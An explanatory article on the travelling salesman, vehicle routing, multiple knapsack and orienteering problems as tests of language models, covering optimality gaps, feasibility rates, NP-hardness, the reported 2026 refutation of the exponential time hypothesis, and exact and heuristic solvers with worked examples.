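# Travelling salesman, vehicle routing, multiple knapsack and orienteering as tests of language models

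## What the four problems ask, and what it means to solve them

Combinatorial optimisation is the study of how to pick the best option from a finite but very large number of them, such as the best order in which to visit places or the best choice of things to carry. Four of its standard problems are the travelling salesman problem, the capacitated vehicle routing problem, the multiple knapsack problem and the orienteering problem. Carriers, planners and mathematicians have worked on them for decades. More recently, researchers have used them to test language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, partly because a computer can generate unlimited new examples and check the answers without a human judge.

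The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. A nurse faces it when she has to visit twelve patients at home and return to the clinic. She knows the distance between any two addresses and only has to choose the order of her visits.

The capacitated vehicle routing problem involves planning routes for several vehicles, each of which can carry only a limited load. For example, a bakery might use a few vans to supply forty cafés, each of which has ordered a certain number of trays. Every van starts and ends at the bakery, which is called the depot. The bakery has to decide which cafés each van visits and in what order, so that the total distance is as short as possible.

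The multiple knapsack problem, the only one of the four without a map, is about packing. For example, a family has three suitcases, each with a weight limit, and more belongings than will fit. Each item has a weight and a value, and either goes into one suitcase or stays at home. The family wants the total value of what it packs to be as high as possible.

The orienteering problem combines choosing which places to visit with planning a route between them. Suppose a tourist has one day in a city, must be back at her hotel by six, and cannot reach every sight. The sights are worth different amounts to her, so she has to pick which ones to see, and in what order, to maximize the total value of her visits. The usual formulation limits distance instead of time.

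### Instances, feasible solutions and objective values

The travelling salesman problem is a general question, and an instance is one concrete case of it with the numbers filled in, such as the nurse's twelve addresses on a particular Tuesday. A feasible solution is any answer that follows all the problem's rules, so a round trip that visits every patient once is feasible even if it zigzags across town. The objective value is the number the solver tries to minimize, such as route length for the nurse and the bakery, or maximize, such as total worth for the suitcases and the tourist.

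A very small instance shows the rest of the vocabulary. A hiker has a rucksack that holds 10 kg and three items that could go in it: a tent (6 kg, worth 30), a stove (5 kg, worth 22) and a folding chair (5 kg, worth 21). There are eight possible selections, counting the empty rucksack. Three are too heavy, because the tent plus either of the other items already weighs 11 kg. The best of the five feasible selections is the stove and the chair, which together weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth 43.

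### Integer programs, relaxations and bounds

Software for such problems usually starts from an integer program, which describes an instance using variables that must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Let t be 1 if the hiker packs the tent and 0 if not, and define s for the stove and c for the chair in the same way. The task is then to maximize 30t + 22s + 21c subject to 6t + 5s + 5c ≤ 10. Both expressions are linear, meaning that they only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. All four problems can be written this way, though the routing ones need many more variables and constraints.

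An integer program is difficult because its variables must be whole numbers. If the hiker could pack fractions of items, her problem would be easy, because she could take items in order of worth per kilo until the bag was full. She would pack the whole tent and 4 kg of the stove, four fifths of it, for a total worth of 30 + 17.6 = 47.6. This easier version of the problem is called a relaxation. It also allows every packing of whole items, so no such packing can be worth more than 47.6. A value that no feasible solution can beat is called a bound. Since all the worths here are whole numbers, the hiker can round this bound down to 47. When the aim is a short route, a relaxation gives a lower bound, a length that no real route can be shorter than.

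An exact solver is a program that returns an optimum and a proof that nothing is better. The most common design splits the instance into cases. If the hiker packs the tent, 4 kg remain, neither of the other items fits, and the worth is 30. If she leaves it, the stove and the chair both fit, and the worth is 43. These are the only two cases, so 43 is the optimum. Real solvers may go through millions of cases this way, and they use bounds to avoid most of the work. Once the bound for a case is no better than a solution already found, the solver can discard that case without searching it.

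A heuristic is a method that usually finds good solutions but proves nothing about them. One example is "Take the best worth per kilo first, and skip whatever no longer fits." It does poorly on this instance, where it packs the tent and stops at 30. A second heuristic might then try replacing one item with two others, which immediately gives 43. This is the best packing, but the hiker doesn't know that. If she also has the bound of 47, she knows she is at most 4 short of the best possible.

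### Measuring an answer: the gap and the feasibility rate

To score an answer, researchers compare it with a reference solution, which is the proven optimum where there is one and the best solution known where there is not. The optimality gap is how much worse the answer is, as a share of the reference. When the aim is to minimise,

gap = (cost − reference) / reference

and when the aim is to maximise,

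gap = (reference − value) / reference.

If the nurse's shortest round trip is 64 km and a model proposes one of 67.2 km, the gap is 3.2 / 64, or 5%. If a model packs only the tent, the gap is (43 − 30) / 43, about 30%. The gap on a maximising problem can't exceed 100%, which is the gap for an empty rucksack. The gap on a minimising problem has no upper limit, so a route three times as long as the shortest one has a gap of 200%. A table that lists routing and packing results side by side can therefore mislead, because a 10% gap doesn't represent the same level of performance on both.

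The gap makes sense only for feasible answers. Suppose a model packs the tent and the stove, which are worth 52 but put the rucksack 1 kg over its limit. The formula gives (43 − 52) / 43, or −21%, which would make an infeasible packing look better than the optimum. Breaking a rule nearly always makes an answer look better. A tour is shorter if it skips the most distant patient, and a tourist who ignores the time limit sees more.

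Leaving infeasible answers out of the average creates a second problem, because a model can then improve its average by failing. Suppose that, on a hundred instances, model A gives 40 feasible answers with an average gap of 2%, and model B gives 98 with an average gap of 5%. A has the smaller average gap, but its 40 are probably the small and easy instances, and B may well have done better than 2% on those same 40. Evaluators therefore need to report the feasibility rate, the share of instances on which the answer broke no rule, alongside the gap, since neither figure means much alone. Some evaluators combine the two into one number by counting each infeasible answer as a fixed gap. If that gap is 100%, A's average becomes 60.8% and B's 6.9%. But the choice of penalty is arbitrary, at least for routes, which have no worst possible gap to use. A cleaner remedy is to compare the two models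 on the instances that both answered feasibly, and still report both feasibility rates.

When the reference is only the best solution known, the reported gap can understate the true one. Suppose the best known set of routes for a bakery is 1,000 km, a relaxation proves that no set can be shorter than 980 km, and a model proposes 1,030 km. The reported gap is 3.0%, but the optimum could be anywhere from 980 to 1,000 km, so the true gap could be as large as 50 / 980, or 5.1%. Without a bound like the 980 km, nobody can tell how much larger the true gap might be. Reported gaps also go out of date, because they have to be revised upward whenever someone finds a better solution. A negative gap is possible too, although it could only be an error if the reference were a proven optimum. In this example, a 995 km solution would be a new record. Such a record is a significant result if the reference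 came from years of specialist work, but it may mean little if the evaluator produced the reference by running a quick heuristic for ten seconds.

(Solver programs print a "gap" of their own, the distance between the best solution found so far and the best bound. It needs no reference solution, and it should not be confused with the gap used to score a model.)

### What NP-hardness means

All four problems are NP-hard, and test papers often cite this as the reason the tests are difficult, but NP-hardness has a more precise meaning and supports a weaker conclusion.

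P and NP are classes of yes-or-no questions, and GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) gives their standard definitions. P contains the questions that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size. If that bound is quadratic, doubling the input roughly quadruples the time allowed. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip of at most 64 km?" is in NP because the route itself can serve as the certificate, and a computer can check it by adding up the distances.

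A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. All four problems are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm that solved every instance of any one of them would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

A route of at most 64 km is itself a short proof that such a route exists, but nobody knows a short proof, in general, that no route is shorter than 64 km. Evaluators can therefore quickly check whether a model's answer is feasible and how long it is, but an exact solver may need hours or years to check whether it is the best possible. For large instances, they often compare answers with the best known solution instead.

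Nobody has found a method for the travelling salesman problem whose running time stays polynomial on every instance as the number of places grows. People often explain this difficulty by counting the possible round trips, which number about 6 × 10^16 for twenty places and grow rapidly as places are added. But a large count doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Twenty numbers have 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and any spreadsheet sorts them instantly. As GeekRadar puts it, counting the routes that an unimaginative algorithm tries cannot rule out a cleverer one. For example, a method from 1962 handles twenty places in some 400 million elementary steps, which take a laptop only a moment.

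NP-hardness concerns the worst case as size grows without limit, so a given instance of an NP-hard problem may be easy. A single instance cannot itself be NP-hard, because a trivial program can print its answer. Whole families of instances are easy at any size. For example, if all the places lie on a circle, the shortest round trip follows the circle, and if the rucksack can hold everything, the hiker packs everything. Instances from practice are often manageable too, even large ones. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues solved an instance with 85,900 points from the layout of a computer chip and proved that the tour was the shortest possible.

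Success on many instances is little evidence about the worst case. A program that solves a thousand easy maps instantly may still take far too long on the next one. A language model's success at finding optimal tours through fifty random points therefore has no bearing on whether the problem is NP-hard. NP-hardness also doesn't explain a model's failure on ten points, because ten points allow only 181,440 round trips, and a short program can try them all in about a second.

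### Where the theory stood in late 2026

Whether P equals NP is an open question. GeekRadar reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved at the end of November 2026. A related conjecture was settled a month earlier, and news coverage sometimes confused the two.

NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed an answer for 3-SAT, the problem theorists use to prove many others hard. A 3-SAT instance is a list of conditions, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Their exponential time hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

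An OpenAI model disproved this hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and released a manuscript, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lance Fortnow explains the theorem in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). When each condition involves at most some fixed number of variables, the algorithm decides whether a solution exists, and counts the solutions, in a time of roughly 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n). The hypothesis is false because this exponent grows more slowly than n. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with log log n squared, which still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation at about the same time, and by late November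 Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

This does not lead to a practical solver. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, the formula saves nothing in the exponent at 65,536 variables and about 3% at a million. The algorithm itself is worse than the formula suggests. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the manuscript's parameters that the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a size no computer could store. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes both companies' algorithms as "unlikely to be practical".

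P = NP does not follow either, because subexponential is a much weaker property than polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of 2^√n, which is subexponential but outgrows every fixed power of n. At n = 10,000 it is already a 31-digit number. The new algorithm is far slower than one that takes 2^√n steps.

The travelling salesman problem doesn't benefit either. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that its best general algorithms still take about 2^n steps for n places, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For a group of other graph problems, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) attributes the increase to the requirement that a solution be connected, which takes on the order of n log n variables to express in the natural way. A round trip must also be connected.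 With n log n variables, the exponent in the new bound is about n · √(log n) · log log n, which is larger than n, so going through 3-SAT would be slower than using the method from 1962.

The refutation removed the support for many lower limits on running time that theorists had derived from the hypothesis. One of these was that no algorithm for the travelling salesman problem with points on a plane has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that most such limits survive almost intact under an older, weaker and still unproved conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. For points on a plane, that conjecture still rules out any algorithm whose exponent grows like a power of n smaller than one half.

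## The travelling salesman problem: one shortest round trip

Six cities can illustrate the travelling salesman problem. With coordinates in kilometres, E(−4, 3), A(0, 3) and B(4, 3) form the top row, and F(−4, 0), D(0, 0) and C(4, 0) form the bottom row. Cities in the same column are 3 km apart, neighbours in the same row are 4 km apart, and diagonal neighbours such as D and B are 5 km apart. The two ends of a row are 8 km apart, and opposite corners are about 8.5 km apart. A salesman who starts at D can visit the other five cities in 120 orders. Reversing an order gives the same round trip, so there are 60 different tours.

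Under the nearest-neighbour heuristic, the salesman always goes to the closest unvisited city. From D he goes to A. B and E are then equally close, and here he picks B, then C. Only E and F remain, both at the far end of the map, so he drives 8 km to F, 3 km to E and 5 km home. The whole trip is 26 km.

A local search called 2-opt can repair this tour. It removes two edges (direct legs between consecutive cities) and reconnects the pieces in the only other way that leaves a single round trip. Replacing D–A and C–F with D–C and A–F saves 2 km. Then replacing A–F and E–D with A–E and F–D saves another 2 km.

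| Tour | Legs (km) | Length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-A-B-C-F-E-D | 3 + 4 + 3 + 8 + 3 + 5 | 26 | 18.2% |
| D-C-B-A-F-E-D | 4 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 3 + 5 | 24 | 9.1% |
| D-C-B-A-E-F-D | 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 | 22 | 0% |

The gaps in the table assume that 22 km is the optimum, which 2-opt does not prove. Every tour uses two edges at each city, and the two shortest edges at each of these six cities measure 3 and 4 km. The edges used at each city therefore total at least 7 km, which makes at least 42 km over all six cities. This sum counts every edge twice, once from each end, so no tour is shorter than 21 km. The 22 km tour is therefore at most 1 km longer than the optimum.

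No tour can be as short as 21 km either, because each city would have to use an edge of length 4. B and E each have only one such edge, and both edges lead to A. If A uses both, its two edges add up to 8 km instead of 7. Otherwise, B or E has to use an edge of at least 5 km, which raises its total to 8 km or more. The same conflict arises in the bottom row, where C and F both need an edge to D. Each row therefore adds at least 1 km to the 42, making at least 44, so every tour is at least 22 km long.

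### The integer program and its subtour constraints

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson wrote the problem as an integer program in 1954, to solve an instance with 49 American cities. Their model is still the basis of the best solvers, as Vercesi and Buchanan (2024) point out in *The Dantzig-Fulkerson-Johnson TSP formulation is easy to solve for few subtour constraints*. It has a variable x(i,j) for each pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour uses the edge between them and 0 if not. Six cities need 15 variables. With c(i,j) for the distance, the program is to minimise the sum of c(i,j) · x(i,j) under three kinds of constraint:

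- at every city, the variables of its edges add up to 2;
- for every group S of cities, with at least three cities inside and three outside, the variables of the edges inside S add up to at most |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of cities in S;
- every variable is 0 or 1.

The constraints on groups are called subtour elimination constraints. Suppose two villages lie 100 km apart and each has three houses, 1 km from one another. Without subtour constraints, the shortest solution is a triangle in each village. Every house has its two edges and the total is 6 km, but no edge connects the villages. The shortest real round trip is 204 km. A subtour constraint for the first village allows at most two edges among its three houses, which rules out the triangle. On the six-city map, the shortest pair of triangles totals 24 km, which is longer than the best tour, so the program gives the right answer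 without any subtour constraint.

The constraint is equivalent to requiring at least two edges to cross the boundary of S. Each city has two edges, so counting the edges at every city in S gives 2|S|. This count includes each inner edge twice and each crossing edge once, so there are at most |S| − 1 inner edges exactly when there are at least 2 crossing edges.

There are a great many such groups, some 280 trillion for 49 cities. In 1960 Clair Miller, Albert Tucker and Richard Zemlin found a compact alternative. Their version uses directed variables, so that x(i,j) = 1 means that the salesman drives from i to j, and he enters and leaves every city once. It adds a number u(i) for each city except the starting point, which acts as that city's position in the tour. For every two of these cities it requires

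u(i) − u(j) + n · x(i,j) ≤ n − 1.

If the salesman drives from i to j, the constraint forces u(j) to be at least u(i) + 1. If he does not, it only keeps the two positions within n − 1 of each other, which any real tour satisfies. In a closed loop that misses the starting city, the positions would have to rise at every step and still return to their first value, so the constraints rule out such loops. A problem with 49 cities needs 2,256 of these constraints, which fit in a few lines of code.

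The compact form has a much weaker relaxation. Adding its constraints around a loop of k cities cancels the positions and limits the sum of the loop's variables to k − k/n, whereas Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson's form limits it to k − 1. For a loop of three cities out of a hundred, the limits are 2.97 and 2, so under the compact form a solver that may use fractions can set each variable in a forbidden loop to 0.99. The cause is the large coefficient n on x(i,j), which *Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants* (2026) also singles out in this formulation. General-purpose solvers can handle the compact form on small instances but slow down badly as n grows.

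### What optimal tours look like

When distances are straight lines in the plane, an optimal tour never crosses itself. Two crossing edges are the diagonals of a four-sided figure, and either pair of opposite sides is shorter in total than the two diagonals. One of those pairs reconnects the pieces into a single tour, so a 2-opt move can always remove a crossing and shorten the tour. In the 24 km tour above, A–F and E–D cross halfway, and the last move replaces them with two opposite sides. Because it has no crossings, an optimal tour visits the cities on the outer boundary of the map in their order around it. All six cities here lie on the edge of a rectangle of 8 by 3 km, and the best tour is its perimeter. A tour without crossings can still be far from optimal, and none of this holds for travel times or one-way streets.

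Optimal tours also consist mostly of short edges between near neighbours, but they do not include every short edge. The six-city optimum leaves out A–D, one of the three shortest edges, and the nearest-neighbour method gave a longer tour because it took that edge first. In the optimal tour of a well-known instance with 532 American cities, one edge connects a city to its 22nd nearest neighbour.

For many points scattered at random over an area, the length of the optimal tour is close to

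0.7124 × √(n × area).

The square root has a simple explanation. Each of n points has about area/n to itself, so neighbours lie roughly √(area/n) apart, and n such steps add up to √(n × area). Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved in 1959 that the ratio settles down to a constant, and later researchers estimated its value by computer. For the small instances that most tests use, the formula is too low, because points near the border have neighbours on one side only. In a square with sides of length 1, the averages are:

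| Random points | Formula | Average optimal length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.19 | 3.84 |
| 50 | 5.04 | 5.70 |
| 100 | 7.12 | 7.76 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 71.8 |

The difference stays between 0.5 and 0.7 side lengths, so adding 0.6 to the formula's result gives a usable estimate at any of these sizes. This estimate can be used to check reported scores quickly. If a paper reports an average length of 7.9 on 100 random points, that is 11% above the bare formula but only 1.8% above the true average, which is a good result. An average of 7.2 over a thousand instances would be too low to be right, perhaps because the evaluator counted tours that skip cities or the points were not uniformly random. The check is useless for a handful of cities, such as the six-city map, for which the formula gives 8.5 km.

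Anyone scoring tours on TSPLIB, the standard collection of test instances that Gerd Reinelt assembled, needs to check how distances are rounded, because most of its instances round each distance to a whole number. The optimum for berlin52, which has 52 locations in Berlin, is 7,542 with rounded distances and about 7,544.4 without. If the evaluator forgets to round, an optimal tour will appear to be 0.03% longer than the optimum.

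### Held and Karp's dynamic program

Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp devised the 1962 method that handles twenty places in a moment. It uses the fact that the opening stretch of an optimal tour must be the shortest route through its cities between the same two endpoints. On the six-city map, a salesman who starts at D and passes through A and B to reach C can drive D-A-B-C, which is 10 km, or D-B-A-C, which is 14 km. Whatever he does after C, the 14 km start cannot belong to an optimal tour, so the algorithm discards it.

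The algorithm fills in a table. The entry L(S, j) is the length of the shortest path that starts at D, visits every city in the group S and ends at j. To compute it, the algorithm tries each possible second-to-last city i:

L(S, j) = the smallest value of L(S without j, i) + c(i,j), over all i in S other than j.

The dynamic programming algorithm starts with groups of one city, works up to the group of all cities, and then adds the leg home. *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming* (Bortin, 2026) presents a version of the algorithm in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

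The table has (n − 1) × 2^(n−2) entries. For six cities that is 80, more than the 60 possible tours. For twenty cities it is about 5 million, a tiny fraction of the number of tours. For forty it is about 11 trillion, which would fill 43 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Memory therefore becomes the limit before running time does, and *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) also describes it as the greater obstacle in practice.

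The running time is proportional to n² × 2^n. *TSP Escapes the O(2^n n^2) Curse* (2024) improved this bound for the first time in sixty years, but only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* (late November 2026), Miyamoto still knew of no algorithm for ordinary computers that solves every instance in c^n steps for any constant c below 2.

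*Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the barrier for maps on which more than three sevenths of the cities have no direct connections to one another. This excludes maps with a distance between every two cities. Miyamoto's quantum algorithm takes about 1.71^n steps, down from 1.73^n in 2019. It needs a memory of about 1.71^n words that the quantum computer can read at many addresses at once.

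According to *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), no method that only adds distances and takes minimums, which is roughly what dynamic programming does, can run faster than 2^n.

### Cutting planes, branching and Concorde

Exact solvers for larger instances start from the relaxation of Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson's program, in which variables may take any value between 0 and 1. On the six-city map its optimum is 22 km, which can be explained with a drawing. Circles with a radius of 1.5 km around each city touch but do not overlap, and a tour has to enter and leave each one, which takes at least 6 × 3 = 18 km. If a band 1 km wide is added around the circles of B and C, and another around those of E and F, a tour has to cross each band at least twice, because the two cities inside cannot form a round trip by themselves. This adds at least 4 km, for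 a total of 22 km. The bound also holds for fractional solutions, so the relaxation alone proves the optimum here without going through cases.

The program has too many subtour constraints to write down, so solvers start by solving the relaxation without any. They then look for a group of cities whose boundary the solution crosses less than twice, add the constraint for that group, and solve again. Each added constraint is a cutting plane, which excludes the current solution but no real tour. Finding a violated subtour constraint takes polynomial time. When none is left, the solution may still contain fractions, in which case the solver looks for other inequalities that all tours satisfy.

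Comb inequalities are an important family of cuts. A comb consists of a group of cities, called the handle, and an odd number of other groups, called the teeth, that each partly overlap the handle. *Separating comb inequalities is NP-hard* (October 2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can find violated comb inequalities in general unless P = NP. When the solver finds no more cuts, it branches by picking an edge with a fractional value and treating the tours with that edge and the tours without it as separate cases.

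Concorde, the program by Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal and Cook, works this way. It usually has to add only a small number of subtour constraints. Vercesi and Buchanan calculated that the 49-city instance of 1954 needs only four of its 280 trillion subtour constraints, and their short Python program found them in a fraction of a second. They also proved that the integer program is solvable in polynomial time when the number of subtour constraints stays constant, but is NP-hard when that number grows like any fixed power of n, however small.

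On random points in the plane, Concorde's median running time grows far more slowly than 2^n, according to *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions to the Travelling Salesman Problem*. Size alone does not predict the time, though. Concorde needed 2.2 days on a 48-core cluster for a chip layout with 6,880 points, according to the University of Waterloo's computation log, but under 23 hours on a single core for a layout with 8,197 points, according to the university's *IDA8197* log.

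### Lin-Kernighan search and the largest solved instances

Very good tours are much easier to find than proofs that a tour is the shortest. Most of the best tours come from a form of local search that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published in 1973. It makes a chain of exchanges without fixing the chain's length in advance. In the earlier 26 km tour D-A-B-C-F-E-D, removing C–F leaves an open path of 18 km with ends C and F. The search connects C to D and removes D–A, which gives the 19 km path A-B-C-D-E-F. Closing this path with F–A would give a 24 km tour. The search records that option and continues, connecting A to E and removing E–D to get the 18 km path D-C-B-A-E-F. Closing that path with F–D gives a 22 km tour. Lin-Kernighan reaches this tour in one exchange of three edges, where 2-opt needed two separate improvements, and could have done so even if the 24 km tour had been longer than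 the original.

On random points in the plane, nearest neighbour usually produces tours about 25% longer than the optimum, 2-opt about 5% and Lin-Kernighan about 2%. Repeating the search after small random changes shortens the tours further. The strongest implementation of Lin-Kernighan, Keld Helsgaun's LKH, exchanges up to five edges at each step and considers only a few promising neighbours for each city, chosen using a relaxation of the problem.

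Local search can still get stuck. In 1978, Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz designed instances with one optimal tour and a vast number of second-best tours that can be improved only by exchanging many edges at once. In the 80-city version, improving a second-best tour takes an exchange of at least 30 edges. The integer program solves the same instances easily, with ten subtour constraints. Exact and local search methods therefore fail on different instances, and the record computations use both.

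The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours* lists a chip layout with 85,900 points, solved in 2006, as still the largest instance with a proven shortest tour. That tour measures 142,382,641 units, and solving it meant Concorde had solved every instance in TSPLIB, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The record in 2004 was 24,978 Swedish cities. The largest instance based on real roads is a more recent walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days, according to the University of Waterloo. The previous road record, from 2021, had 57,912 stops in the Netherlands, according to ZME Science's *The perfect pub crawl*.

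The Korean computation used both kinds of program. Helsgaun had found tours of exactly that length in three independent runs by mid-December, and Concorde took about two more months to prove that no shorter tour exists. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* explains that the good tour also speeds up the proof, because it lets the solver discard more cases from the start.

Several smaller instances remain open. For 71,009 cities in China, the best known tour is 4,566,506 units long and the best lower bound is 4,565,452, a difference of 0.024%, according to the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*. The tour may well be optimal, but nobody has proved it.

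### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

LKH does not guarantee the quality of its tour on a new instance. Approximation algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee a tour no longer than a fixed multiple of the optimum. No such algorithm exists for arbitrary distances unless P = NP, but some exist for metric distances, where a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route.

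Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov independently found the classic algorithm in the 1970s. It first builds the shortest network that connects all the cities, which on the six-city map consists of A–D, B–C, E–F, A–B and A–E and measures 17 km. Cities A, C, D and F each have an odd number of edges in this network. The algorithm joins them in pairs with the shortest total distance, here A–C and D–F for 9 km. Every city now has an even number of edges, so a salesman can drive along each edge once and return to his start. The route A-B-C-A-D-F-E-A does this in 26 km. Going straight from C to D avoids the second visit to A and gives the optimal tour of 22 km.

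This lucky result depends on the choice of shortcut, but the method never gives a tour longer than 3/2 of the optimum, which is 33 km for this map. The network is never longer than the optimal tour, because removing one edge from that tour also leaves a connected network. The pairing is at most half as long as the optimal tour, because a tour through the odd cities alone splits into two pairings, and the shorter one is at most half as long as that tour.

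The factor 3/2 stood for more than forty years. Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan (2024), in *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP*, replaced the shortest network with a random one drawn from the solution of the relaxation, and proved that the expected length is at most 3/2 − 10^−36 times the optimum. Later work raised the improvement to about 10^−34, which is negligible in practice but shows that 3/2 is not the limit. Karlin and colleagues also knew of no instance on which their algorithm's expected length exceeds 4/3 of the optimum. Guaranteeing a factor below 123/122, or about 0.8% above the optimum, is NP-hard. The problem is easier for points in the plane, where Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that polynomial algorithms can come as close to the optimum as anyone likes.

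The 4/3 conjecture is about the relaxation's integrality gap, the largest possible ratio between the length of the shortest tour and the optimum of the relaxation. In one example, villages line three long parallel roads of equal length, whose ends lie close together on both sides. The relaxation can use each road once and join the ends with half-edges, for a total length of about three roads. A round trip crosses the map an even number of times, so it must cover one of the roads twice, for a total of about four. The integrality gap is therefore at least 4/3, and the conjecture is that it is exactly 4/3. A proof would mean that, for metric distances, the bound behind Concorde is never more than a quarter below the optimal length.

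The conjecture was still open in November 2026, even for graphic instances, in which the distance between two cities is the number of steps between them in a network. Researchers have been closing in from several sides:

- Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, extended the computer enumeration that supports it to 14 cities. On the way they found that the published lists for 11 and 12 cities were incomplete.
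- Villa, Vercesi and colleagues (2026) proved it for every instance whose relaxed solution has at most n + 8 variables above zero.
- Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, lowered the best factor for graphic instances from 1.4 to 89/64, about 1.39, the first progress there in 14 years.

Nathan Klein, one of the three researchers who first improved on the 3/2 factor, told the blog Computational Complexity that he expects 4/3 to be the right factor for algorithms too. That is a separate question, because an algorithm that does not use this relaxation might do better.

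### Instances that slow Concorde down

Some instances need exponentially many subtour constraints, although Concorde's record suggests that a few are always enough. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) prove this in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*. They construct instances on which the integer program, given any smaller collection of these constraints, returns a disconnected solution that is cheaper than every real tour. For n cities, the number required grows at least in proportion to 1.618^n (1.618 is the golden ratio) when distances depend on the direction of travel, and at least in proportion to 1.618^(n/2) for metric instances. For 100 cities, 1.618^(n/2) is about 28 billion. Such instances also exist among points in the plane.

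Concorde's solve times on these instances grow exponentially, although their integrality gaps are tiny, meaning that the relaxation gives almost exactly the right length. An evaluator who only needs to score a tour to within a fraction of a percent can therefore stop early and use the bound. The slow part is ruling out the last few candidates. William Cook and Mark Hartmann proved in 1990 that solvers of this type, specifically programs that branch on single edges, need exponential time on some instances. The new instances show the effect in Concorde itself, using only points on a map.

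## The capacitated vehicle routing problem: several routes with limited loads

In 1959, five years after the 49-city tour, George Dantzig and John Ramser asked how an oil company should send its trucks from one terminal to many petrol stations. One truck could not carry all the orders, so the company had to divide the stations among several trucks. Researchers now call this the capacitated vehicle routing problem.

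As in the bakery example, all routes start and end at a depot, and the goal is to minimize their total length. An instance gives the demand of each customer, the distance between every two places, and the capacity Q of each vehicle. Every customer is on exactly one route, and the demands on a route add up to at most Q. Most test instances do not fix the number of routes. A feasible solution then exists whenever no customer orders more than Q, because each customer can have its own vehicle. With a fixed number of vehicles, even finding a feasible solution is NP-hard.

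The travelling salesman problem is the special case in which one vehicle can carry all the demands and distances are metric. Joining two routes into one then never adds length, so a single round trip is the best solution. At the other extreme, if all customers live in one apartment building 1 km from the depot, every route is 2 km long and the shortest solution is the one with the fewest vehicles. Finding it is the bin packing problem of fitting items of given sizes into as few equal boxes as possible. In most instances, the two problems interact, because the best way to divide the customers among vehicles depends on how long each vehicle's round trip becomes.

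The six-point map from the previous section can serve as an example if D is the depot, each of the other five points has a demand of 1, and each vehicle holds 3 units. There are 86 feasible solutions. One of the shortest is 26 km long and consists of the routes D-C-B-A-D (14 km) and D-E-F-D (12 km). Its mirror image, D-F-E-A-D and D-B-C-D, has the same length.

The shortest single tour of the same map is 22 km long, but it puts 5 units on a vehicle that holds 3. A scorer that adds up distances without checking loads would give this tour a gap of −15.4% and rank it above the best valid answer. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization*, count every infeasible answer as a gap of 100%. They also divide the difference between the answer and the reference by the larger of the two lengths, so a feasible answer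 can never reach 100%. This makes their gaps smaller than the usual ones. For example, a solution twice as long as the reference has a gap of 50% instead of 100%.

### The savings method

Geoff Clarke and John Wright published a simple heuristic for the problem in 1964. It starts with a separate trip to every customer and then merges routes. If a vehicle drives from customer i straight to customer j, it skips one return to the depot and one trip out again, which saves

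s(i,j) = c(D,i) + c(D,j) − c(i,j).

The method goes through the pairs of customers i and j from the largest saving to the smallest. It merges two routes if i is next to the depot on one, j is next to the depot on the other, and the combined load fits in one vehicle.

| Step | Merge | Saving (km) | Total length (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | five single trips | | 42 |
| 1 | B with C | 6 | 36 |
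| 2 | E with F | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | A with B | 4 | 26 |
| 4 | A with E | 4 | load of 5, rejected |

Here the method finds the optimum. If the vehicles held 5 units, it would also carry out step 4 and reach the 22 km tour. But it never undoes a merge, so an early choice can leave customers that fit badly into the remaining vehicles. On standard instances its solutions are usually several per cent longer than the best known ones, and solvers often use them as a starting point.

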